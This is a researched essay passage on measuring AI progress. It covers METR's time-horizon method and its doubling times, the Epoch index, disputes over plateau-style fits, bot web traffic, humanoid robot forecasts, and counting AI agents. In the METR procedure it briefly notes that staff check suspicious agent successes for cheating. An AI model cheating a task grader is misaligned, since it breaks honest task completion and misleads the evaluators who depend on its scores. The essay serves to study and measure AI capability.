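Researchers usually respond by writing a harder benchmark, but scores on a new test can't extend the trend line from an old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that models can score well and still have little practical use. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

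### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, wanted one scale that could cover both weak and strong systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed using the time that people need for a task as the measure of its difficulty. An AI system's time horizon is then the length of task it completes half the time. The procedure, which METR sets out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

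1. Skilled contractors do each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, normally six times each. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and staff check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
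4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the time horizon.

The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

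A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

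The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than someone who knows the code.

### Has the doubling time kept shrinking?

| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon | Before or after METR's correction of March 2026 |
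|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | After |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | After |

The correction fixed a mistake in how METR fitted its curves, and it lowered the figures for recent systems by up to 20 percent. The figure for Opus 4.6, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

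In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised set of tasks and new growth rates. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. All three figures predate the correction, so they are probably a few percent too short.

Even at a steady doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would grow about 8,000-fold in seven years. But the doubling time has fallen to 89 days, so growth has accelerated. Because the longer periods include the recent years, comparing the three doubling times understates how much faster growth has been in recent years than in the early ones.

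It's less clear how large the acceleration was. Using its old tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. For the same AI systems, the new tasks lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 percent. METR notes that its revised doubling time is within the old estimate's margin of error. But that margin describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept most of the old ones. METR concludes that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, and so give a slightly different trend.

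It is harder to say whether the doubling time is still shrinking. For systems released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one. Scores since then are too imprecise to settle the question. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5. If its true horizon is 12 hours, the doubling time between the two was about 104 days. At 5 hours it would be about a year, and at 66 hours about six weeks. Including the error in GPT-5's own score would widen this range. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be a statistical artifact, which seems right to me.

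### What a second measure adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch uses AI systems' benchmark scores to jointly estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each system. Old and new benchmarks can share the scale because some systems have been tested on both. However, a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work.

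Each extra point on Epoch's index multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor, so a steady yearly gain in points corresponds to a constant doubling time. Epoch estimates that the best score rose by roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterward, an increase of about 90 percent in the rate. It has kept close to that pace. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives Epoch's figure as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows its leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

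So the index sped up once, in 2024, and then grew steadily. That agrees with METR's series, as far as that series can be interpreted. But the two measures are not fully independent, because both depend on tasks that a program can mark, mostly in fields such as coding and mathematics. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. This training works best where a program can check the answer, so it would raise both measures even if other abilities improved more slowly.

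There is one report of a second speed-up. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained on the company's own version of the index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (Whether AI itself caused this is a question for a later section.)

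That estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress was the same before and after it. A single step differs from acceleration because the rate doesn't stay higher afterward. If an index that rises 15 points a year jumps once by an extra 7, it gains 22 points that year and 15 the next.

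Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out a jump alone as the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and agreed, but found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. That would still be acceleration, but less than the figure of 1.9 suggests.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A single company can also improve faster than the field, such as when it is catching up with a rival. The public index and OpenAI's figures show nothing close to a doubling of the rate, so I think the second speed-up is plausible at one company but unproven for AI in general.

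### The S-curve that flattened too early

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 systems that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. METR's researchers had also fitted a logistic curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

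Both results can come from the same data because the two teams measured errors differently. METR worked with the logarithm of the horizon, where an error of a factor of two counts the same for every system. Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to the horizon itself. On that scale, predicting 8 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 4 gives a squared error of 16, while predicting 160 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 137 gives one of 529. A few systems from 2024 and 2025 therefore largely determined the shape of their curve, and the horizons rose in a roughly straight line over that short period.

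They also proposed an explanation for a plateau. In their second model, a system's horizon is a product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

The base ability b comes from training larger models on more data. The reasoning ability r comes from newer training in step-by-step work, and counts as zero for systems without that training. Both depend on the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each ability contributes. If b and r follow successive S-curves, like the technologies in the history of computing, their product can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues proved more generally that a product of evenly spaced S-curves starts out exponential, grows at a gradually falling percentage rate as its components level off one by one, and goes flat after the last inflection point.

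This model, fitted to METR's data, put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattened toward a plateau.

The paper compares five curves by mean squared error. The last column shows the square root of each error, which is the size of a typical miss in minutes, the unit the horizons appear to use.

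| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two abilities, each an S-curve | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two abilities, each a flexible curve | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two abilities, each exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The S-curves have lower errors in the table, but Ge and colleagues warn against concluding that they are clearly better. All five errors are in-sample, meaning they measure how well each curve fits the data used to draw it. The two-ability models have more parameters than METR's curve, which usually improves such a fit. The comparison also puts METR's exponential at a disadvantage, because only the single logistic curve was designed to minimize the error in the table. Ge and colleagues add that multiplying the two abilities is an unproven assumption, that a fuller model would include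 more than two, and that the plateau is "baked into" a model that allows for no further breakthroughs. They say they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, without making a rigorous forecast of their own.

Later systems rose above the single logistic curve. The curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's old tasks, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 had already reached about 4.8 hours on those tasks. METR published that score in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the 15 systems did not include Opus 4.5.

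Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours, and Mythos scored at least 16. Those scores are on METR's new tasks, which raised GPT-5's score by 55 percent. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same proportion would put it at about 7 hours, still less than half of Mythos's score. Astral Codex Ten chose this fit as its top example of a premature S-curve, which is a fair criticism of the curve, though a little unfair to people who had hedged it so carefully.

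The older exponential also made a poor forecast. Starting from GPT-5's score of 3.6 hours on the new tasks, a doubling every seven months would give about 6.5 hours in February 2026, a little over half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. The two-ability model had nearly the same forecast for those months, so it was also too low. This poor fit isn't evidence against the model's more general claim that progress will flatten unless developers find something as productive as reasoning. The model predicted a plateau starting in the second half of 2026, and by then METR's original tasks could no longer have shown it.

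### Are all doublings equally hard?

METR's curve is based on the assumption that doubling the length of a task always makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems succeeded at it, then fitted a flexible curve to the relationship between difficulty and the time the task takes a human.

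METR's assumption is close to correct for most task lengths. Between 2 and 30 minutes, though, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's plot.

To check that the bend wasn't just a quirk of the data, they divided the tasks into 79 families, hid about a fifth of the families at a time, and predicted the results on the hidden ones. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both models predicted better than the straight line on all 12, and much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For any single system, the gain was usually too small to distinguish from chance.

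GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. Almost all of that elevenfold increase falls within the flat stretch, so it required less improvement than it seemed to. The flat stretch did not inflate the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian's paper doesn't imply that the speed-up of 2024 was an illusion. They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After they adjusted the scale, the points were almost identical to METR's, sharing 99.6 percent of the variation. METR's straight line averages over tasks of every length, so its scores follow ability closely even where the conversion into minutes is inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, only that a tenfold gain in minutes always means the same thing.

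How long a task takes people can also be unrelated to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success at understanding videos and at a broad range of ordinary work tasks. For software tasks longer than about 30 hours, nobody knows whether difficulty for AI rises steeply with human time or barely rises at all.

### What happens beyond 16 hours?

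A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR can measure one only if it has enough tasks that the system fails. The tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The later set includes only a few longer ones. When a system succeeds at most of the available tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on β, the steepness of the fitted curve. An agent that succeeds at 70 percent of eight-hour tasks would have a horizon of 19 hours if β is 1 and 44 hours if β is 0.5. This is why METR labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and why its figure for Mythos is only a lower bound.

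Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, so a single 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of skilled work before any AI system tried it. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used just five difficult tasks. In one, the agent had to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget.

On 20 November 2026, METR released a longer-range version of its time horizon plot in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds tasks that would take people much longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account from MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities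 are still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in 2026, at least for work that a program can check.

AI systems did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure judgment at only one point in time, so they can't show how quickly it is improving. But they suggest that the well-known trend describes the abilities that are easiest to train and measure.

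Records from real work also give lower figures. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents therefore succeed half the time on tasks of around two hours, compared with 16 or more on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures like these from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's plot badly overstates what AI can do. He also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts had implied.

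He is right about the level, and METR says much the same about its own tasks, which are cleaner than most paid work. Some of the gap also comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. A researcher who knows the project finishes sooner than METR's contractors would, so the same job counts as a shorter task at OpenAI.

OpenAI's agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon more than doubled in seven months. This growth is fast and roughly in line with METR's older trend, but two readings aren't enough to tell whether it is speeding up. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved.

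## Do machines already outnumber people?

If every processor counts as a machine, machines outnumbered people by about the year 2000, but people still outnumber factory robots by about 1,700 to one.

Processors are the clearest case of machines outnumbering people. David Tennenhouse, then Intel's director of research, estimated in *Proactive Computing* (2000) that manufacturers would produce about 8 billion processors that year, when the world had 6 billion people. He expected about 2 percent to go into ordinary computers and the rest into cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Arm, whose designs are used in nearly all smartphones, reported that its customers shipped about 29 billion chips in the year to March 2024.

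Connected devices were the next to outnumber people, in 2008 or 2009, according to a 2011 estimate by Cisco, which sells network equipment. IoT Analytics, a market research firm, expected 21 billion connected devices by the end of 2025, not counting phones or computers. Mobile subscriptions passed the world's population in the mid-2010s and reached about 9 billion in 2024, according to the ITU. But many people have two SIM cards, and the GSMA, the phone networks' trade association, found that only about 5.8 billion people had a subscription of their own that year.

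The main source for robots is the industry's own association, the International Federation of Robotics. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) gives its latest count, and *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) gives its figure for service robots, which do jobs such as moving goods or cleaning floors. The federation also counted humanoid robots for the first time, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The car figure comes from Lichtenberg's *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (2026).

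| What counts as a machine | Latest figure | Compared with 8.3 billion people | When it passed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 29 billion shipped in the year to March 2024 (Arm) | 3.5 per person in one year | By about 2000 |
| Connected devices, without phones and computers | 21 billion in 2025 (IoT Analytics) | 2.5 per person | About 2008, with phones and computers included |
| Mobile subscriptions | About 9 billion in 2024 (ITU) | 1.1 per person | Mid-2010s |
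| Cars | About 1.5 billion in 2026 (Lichtenberg) | 1 for every 5.5 people | Not yet |
| Industrial robots in operation | 5 million in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics) | 1 for every 1,700 people | Not yet |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 sold in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics) | 1 for every 33,000 people | Not yet |
| Humanoid robots | About 7,000 sold in 2025 (The Straits Times) | 1 for every 1.2 million people | Not yet |

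The service and humanoid figures cover only one year's sales, so the number of robots in use is higher. The humanoid count also leaves out robots sold to consumers and armies. Both gaps are far too small to change the answer.

Hardly anyone noticed when processors passed people, which is a good reason not to treat such a crossover as a tipping point. A processor in a washing machine doesn't build other processors, and its owner may not know it is there. (Whether more machines means more capability is a separate question, discussed below.)

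The number of factory robots is growing, but not explosively. The stock rose by 9 percent in 2025 and has a little more than doubled in seven years. At that rate, it would reach 10 billion in the 2110s. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the stock grew by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones leaving service. Growth also depends heavily on China, which installed almost 60,000 more robots than in 2024, while the other countries together installed roughly the same number as the year before.

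### Did bots overtake people online in 2026?

Machines can surpass people on some measures, such as web traffic, through software alone. In June 2026, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, reported that bots made 57.5 percent of web page requests. A bot here is any program that fetches pages automatically, from a search engine's crawler to an AI agent. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that bots had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history," according to HotHardware.

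Cloudflare's own earlier figures are hard to reconcile with "the first time". In its review of 2025, Cloudflare (2025) divided bots into AI bots, Google's crawler and all others. The others alone made half of all page requests at the start of that year, seven percentage points more than people did. In early June 2025 the gap reached 25 points. PPC Land puts the average human share for 2025 at 43.5 percent, so bots of all kinds made about 56.5 percent of requests, only one point less than in June 2026. Cloudflare may have classified bots differently in the two sets of figures. If it didn't, bots had overtaken people by the start of 2025, long before Prince announced it.

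The result also depends on which requests count. Affiverse's *Cloudflare Bot Data Raises New Questions for Affiliate Attribution* (2026) explains that Cloudflare's chart covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. When a person opens a news article, the browser fetches that file and then often dozens of images, fonts and scripts. A bot collecting only the text can skip them. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports that, in Cloudflare's data for all file types, bots made 34.8 percent of requests in June 2026. Together, the two shares imply that each page a person opened led to about two and a half times as many total requests as each page a bot opened.

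On the same network in the same month, bots were well ahead of people on the narrower measure and well behind on the broader one. Their share on the broader measure is growing too, from 30.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5 percent a year later. At that pace, they would pass people in 2029.

Even then, it wouldn't follow that bots outnumber people, because one bot can make many requests. Suppose ten people each read 30 web pages in an evening, and one of them also asks an AI agent to find a cheap holiday. The agent opens 1,000 pages. Software has made 77 percent of the page requests, but there are ten people and only one agent, which is working for one of them. Requests don't measure time either. A person watching a two-hour film may open one page, while the agent could open its thousand in minutes.

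The national figures suggest that bots' share of requests has little to do with population. According to HotHardware, bots make 92.4 percent of requests in Gibraltar and 76.2 percent in Singapore. TechnologyChecker puts the share in Mexico at 11.8 percent. Singapore has many data centers, and a bot's requests come from wherever its server is, whereas Mexicans mostly browse on their phones.

Other companies get different figures. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports that the security firm Thales puts the bot share at 53 percent and dates the crossover to 2023. Thales measures the sites and services it defends, such as login pages, and these attract more bots than the average web page. No company can see the whole web; Cloudflare, for example, handles more than 20 percent of it.

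Telling bots from people is also getting harder. Some AI agents use an ordinary browser and imitate human behavior, so they may pass as people, while detection systems sometimes block real visitors. On 24 September 2026, the bot share in Cloudflare's data rose by about two percentage points in one day, with simultaneous jumps in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare had changed how it classifies bots, which seems likely because real traffic rarely shifts that suddenly in three countries at once.

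Crawlers collecting text to train AI systems still made up 67.5 percent of AI traffic, although many reports attributed the crossover to agents that shop and book flights for people. Traffic from agents that take actions on websites grew about 80-fold in a year, according to HUMAN Security figures that Osmonbekov cites, but it started from very little. In Cloudflare's data for the third quarter of 2026, visits on behalf of a user accounted for less than 4 percent of AI crawling. That figure would miss agents that pass as people, so the true share could be higher.

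Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for detecting and blocking bots and is building a market in which AI companies pay publishers for their content. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post about that market, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that more than half of "traffic on the Internet" is now non-human. This claim is much broader than the company's chart supports, since the chart excludes video and most other files. The underlying data are still useful, and anyone can check them on Cloudflare Radar's public dashboard, *Bot Traffic Worldwide*.

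### How fast would robots have to multiply?

Forecasts that robots will outnumber people are easier to test, because each one implies a growth rate. In 2018 the British futurologist Ian Pearson predicted that the number of robots would grow by 20 percent a year, from 57 million to 9.4 billion by 2048. At that rate, 57 million robots would become 9.4 billion in 28 years, so the arithmetic works. But there were fewer than 2.5 million industrial robots in 2018, so most of his 57 million must have been household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners. His forecast could therefore come true without any robot that can do a person's job.

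Elon Musk made a bolder claim about humanoids at a Tesla event in 2023, when he said that there might eventually be more than one for every person (Prakash, 2023, *Elon Musk says that A.I. ‘humanoid robots’ will eventually outnumber people*). He gave no date then, but in October 2024 he told a conference in Riyadh that there would be at least 10 billion by 2040.

Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoids by 2060. According to Lichtenberg, it expects yearly shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. He puts annual growth at 86 percent, though the two shipment figures imply 91 percent. The headline forecast, that more people will own a humanoid than a car, doesn't quite follow from the numbers, because it compares robots in 2060 with cars today, and 3 billion robots could have fewer than 3 billion owners. Three billion humanoids would be less than a third of the human population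 the UN expects by then.

To work out what these forecasts require, we start from about 100,000 humanoids at the end of 2026, which assumes Bank of America is right about that year. That is probably too high, given that 7,000 were sold in 2025. For comparison, the table also gives the growth in the number of American motor vehicles, from the Federal Highway Administration, and in smartphone sales, from the research firm IDC.

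| What grows | From | To | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, Musk's forecast | 100,000 in 2026 | 10 billion in 2040 | 128% |
| Humanoids, Bank of America's forecast | 100,000 in 2026 | 3 billion in 2060 | 35% |
| All robots, Pearson's forecast | 57 million | 9.4 billion in 2048 | 20% |
| Industrial robots, actual | Under 2.5 million in 2018 | 5 million in 2025 | A little over 10% |
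| American motor vehicles, actual | 8,000 in 1900 | 470,000 in 1910 | 50% |
| American motor vehicles, actual | 470,000 in 1910 | 9.2 million in 1920 | 35% |
| American motor vehicles, actual | 9.2 million in 1920 | 26.7 million in 1930 | 11% |
| Smartphones sold per year, actual | 174 million in 2009 | 1 billion in 2013 | 55% |

Musk's forecast requires the number of humanoids to multiply by about 2.3 every year for 14 years. Starting from 50,000 robots at the end of 2026 would raise that factor only to 2.4, and starting from 20,000 would raise it to about 2.6. The number of cars in the United States grew much more slowly than that even when there were only a few thousand, and the growth rate kept falling as the number rose. Smartphones spread faster than cars, but a smartphone is small and replaced a phone that most buyers already had. Even so, yearly smartphone sales peaked in 2016 at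 about 1.5 billion.

To go from 4.4 billion robots to 10 billion in 2040, the last year of Musk's forecast, manufacturers would have to build 5.6 billion of them, about 60 times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year. Bank of America expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to just under $17,000 by 2030. At $17,000 per robot, the parts alone would cost about $95 trillion, roughly four-fifths of world economic output in 2025. Building that many would therefore require far cheaper robots or a far larger economy.

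The World Economic Forum's *Humanoid robots offer both disruption and promise. Here’s why* repeats the idea that billions of humanoids could be working by 2040, without naming the source. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of a $38 billion market in 2035. At $17,000 per robot, that would buy only about 2.2 million robots that year, five years before the date given for billions.

Bank of America's forecast is less extreme but still assumes rapid growth. If its shipment figures are right, about 2.4 million humanoids will exist by the end of 2030, and their number must then grow by 27 percent a year for 30 years to meet the forecast. At that rate, there would be 53 million in 2043 and about 57 times as many 17 years later. The world had about 53 million cars in 1950, and their number has grown 28-fold in the 76 years since. The bank expects an aging population and a shortage of workers to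 create the demand. That is plausible, but employers were also short of workers in 2025, when humanoid sales were tiny.

All three forecasters benefit from attention to robots. Pearson was a consultant who sold his views of the future. Musk's company is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, which he expects to be worth more than Tesla's car business in the long run. His pay plan, which Tesla's shareholders approved in 2025, depends partly on delivering a million of the robots. Bank of America earns fees when companies raise money and when investors trade their shares. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong. But the International Federation of Robotics, which represents robot makers, also has reason to be optimistic, and its forecast for industrial robots is much more modest. It expects factories to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7 percent a year.

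### Why Brooks doubts the humanoid boom

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called Musk's vision of robots in the home "pure fantasy thinking," Lichtenberg reports. His objections concern robots' hands more than growth rates.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that developers are collecting the wrong data. Several companies train humanoids on videos of people doing chores, hoping that the robots will learn manual skills much as language models learned to write from text. But a video doesn't record what a hand feels. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people rely on them constantly, such as when they notice a glass slipping. Brooks points out that engineers spent decades working out how to record sound and images before AI systems learned from them, and that nothing comparable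 exists for touch.

Brooks also worries about falls. A walking robot needs powerful motors to constantly correct its balance. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much, so a fall that is harmless in a small robot is dangerous in a full-sized one. He advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-sized walking robot. This would be a serious problem in a kitchen, but much less of one in a fenced-off part of a warehouse.

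The sales so far fit his doubts. An official of the International Federation of Robotics told Reuters, in the report The Straits Times carried, that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work. Research institutes bought them, or companies used them to collect training data. Carmakers, among the earliest customers, had only a handful or a few dozen in each plant. This is weak evidence about 2040, because any new product starts with trials. But it does mean falling prices won't be enough, since a cheap robot that can't do the job isn't worth buying.

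Brooks had already objected to exponential forecasts in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), using the iPod as an example. The storage in a $400 model doubled repeatedly, from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Continued yearly doubling would have brought it to 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year had 256 because hardly anyone needed more in their pocket. He added that new hardware spreads slowly because people keep using equipment they have already paid for.

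Brooks has an interest too, as a founder of Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses. He expects robots to spread, but he thinks that successful ones will have wheels, that some won't have two arms, and that companies will still call them humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics requires a humanoid to look human and work on its own in places designed for people, but it doesn't require legs. Some of the machines Brooks expects might therefore count as humanoids, so Bank of America's number could turn out to be right even if Brooks is right about how the robots will be designed.

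### Could robots build the robots?

One mechanism could, in principle, make the number of robots double every year or faster. If robots did all the work of making robots, including the mining, the parts and the new factories, then more robots would mean faster production. The growth rate would be

g = s / w

Here s is the share of robots that make other robots, and w is the number of years one robot would need to do all the work that goes into a new one. The doubling time is 0.69w/s. If each new robot takes two years of robot work and half the robots are making others, the number grows by 25 percent of its current size per year and doubles every 2.8 years. (This ignores robots that wear out.)

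We can estimate w roughly from today's prices. Suppose half of the $35,000 cost of a humanoid's parts ultimately pays for labor, at $15,000 a year. That buys about 1.2 years of human work. A robot that worked no faster than a person and for the same hours would also take 1.2 years to make another robot. Even if every robot did nothing else, their number would barely grow at the rate Musk's forecast requires. But a robot could work day and night, which would cut the time to a little over three months. Only about a fifth of the robots would then have to make others to meet the forecast. So a doubling time of under a year isn't absurd, provided that robots are as capable as people at every step.

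Engineers have studied self-replicating machines in most detail for the Moon, where sending workers is expensive. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a NASA study, sketched a 100-ton "seed" factory that would mine lunar soil, use solar power and build a copy of itself in a year. If the number of humanoids also doubled every year, starting from 100,000 in 2026, it would reach 10 billion in 2043, three years later than Musk predicted. The study assumed that the factory could make nearly all of its own parts, and nobody has built such a factory in the four decades since.

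Philip Metzger and colleagues (2013), in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, modeled a more gradual start. People on Earth would first control the machines remotely and send the parts that were hardest to make, and the lunar industry would gradually stop needing those shipments. In the model, 12 tonnes of equipment sent over about 20 years led to 60 humanoid robots, while 41 tonnes and faster manufacturing led to as many as 100,000. This wide range makes the model a poor guide to dates, but it shows how strongly the outcome depends on manufacturing speed.

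Since about 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has run factories where its robots assemble more robots, sometimes for weeks with nobody present. Yet the world's stock of industrial robots grows by only about 10 percent a year. Assembly is just one step, and people still do much of the work of making the motors, bearings and chips, and of building the factories. Fanuc also has no reason to make more robots than its customers order.

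People would remain a bottleneck even if robots took over most of these steps. Suppose robots did 90 percent of the work and each new humanoid still needed a tenth of the 1.2 years of human labor. Building 5.6 billion humanoids in 2040 would then take about 650 million human workers, more than a sixth of the world's workforce. To keep doubling at that pace, robots would have to take over nearly all of the remaining tenth, which would probably include the jobs hardest to automate.

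## How many workers' worth of thinking do AI systems do?

A company with a spare computer chip can add another AI agent by starting a new copy of a program it already has, while building another humanoid robot takes metal, motors and labor. AI agents could therefore multiply much faster than robots, though they are hard to count.

### What counts as one agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. This definition separates agents from simple chatbots fairly well, but it doesn't specify what counts as one agent. One model can run as thousands of copies at once, and a copy may last a few seconds or several days.

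An online shop's customer-service agent might handle 10,000 six-minute conversations a day. The shop has one agent if it counts the products it has set up, 10,000 a day if it counts sessions, and about 42 on average if it counts the copies running at once.

Forecasters rarely specify what they count as an AI agent. NewsDrum reported in January 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted agents would soon outnumber people, and that Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce aimed to deploy a billion agents within a year. In NDTV's *More AI Agents Than Humans?* (2026), the futurist Mike Walsh makes the same prediction as Zuckerberg and mentions ChatGPT as an early sign. In the same piece, the AI specialist Srinivas Padmanabhuni uses "agent" only for systems that carry out multi-step goals without a person approving every decision, which would exclude most of what people do with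 ChatGPT. Andile Ngcaba, a South African technology investor, expects living people to be "a fraction" of the number of agents on the internet within two to three years, according to ITWeb (2026).

If every chatbot reply counted as a session, such forecasts would come true almost at once. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. That is about one message a day for every two people in the world.

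The best-known ratio of agents to people is one that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hopes to reach. He said in March 2026 that in ten years the company would "hopefully" have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents (Angelo, 2026, *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI’s future*). Angelo also reports that the consulting firm McKinsey has about 25,000 agents alongside 40,000 employees. The agent figure could count programs that staff have set up or programs running at once, which might be very different amounts of work.

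Anthropic's figure is clearer. In August 2026, it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If 30,000 was the average for the month, the agents ran for about 22 million hours, which is how much 140,000 people would work at 160 hours each. Anthropic also screened more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from these agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. But running time is a poor measure of work, since an agent may finish in minutes what would take a person an hour, or run all night without producing anything useful.

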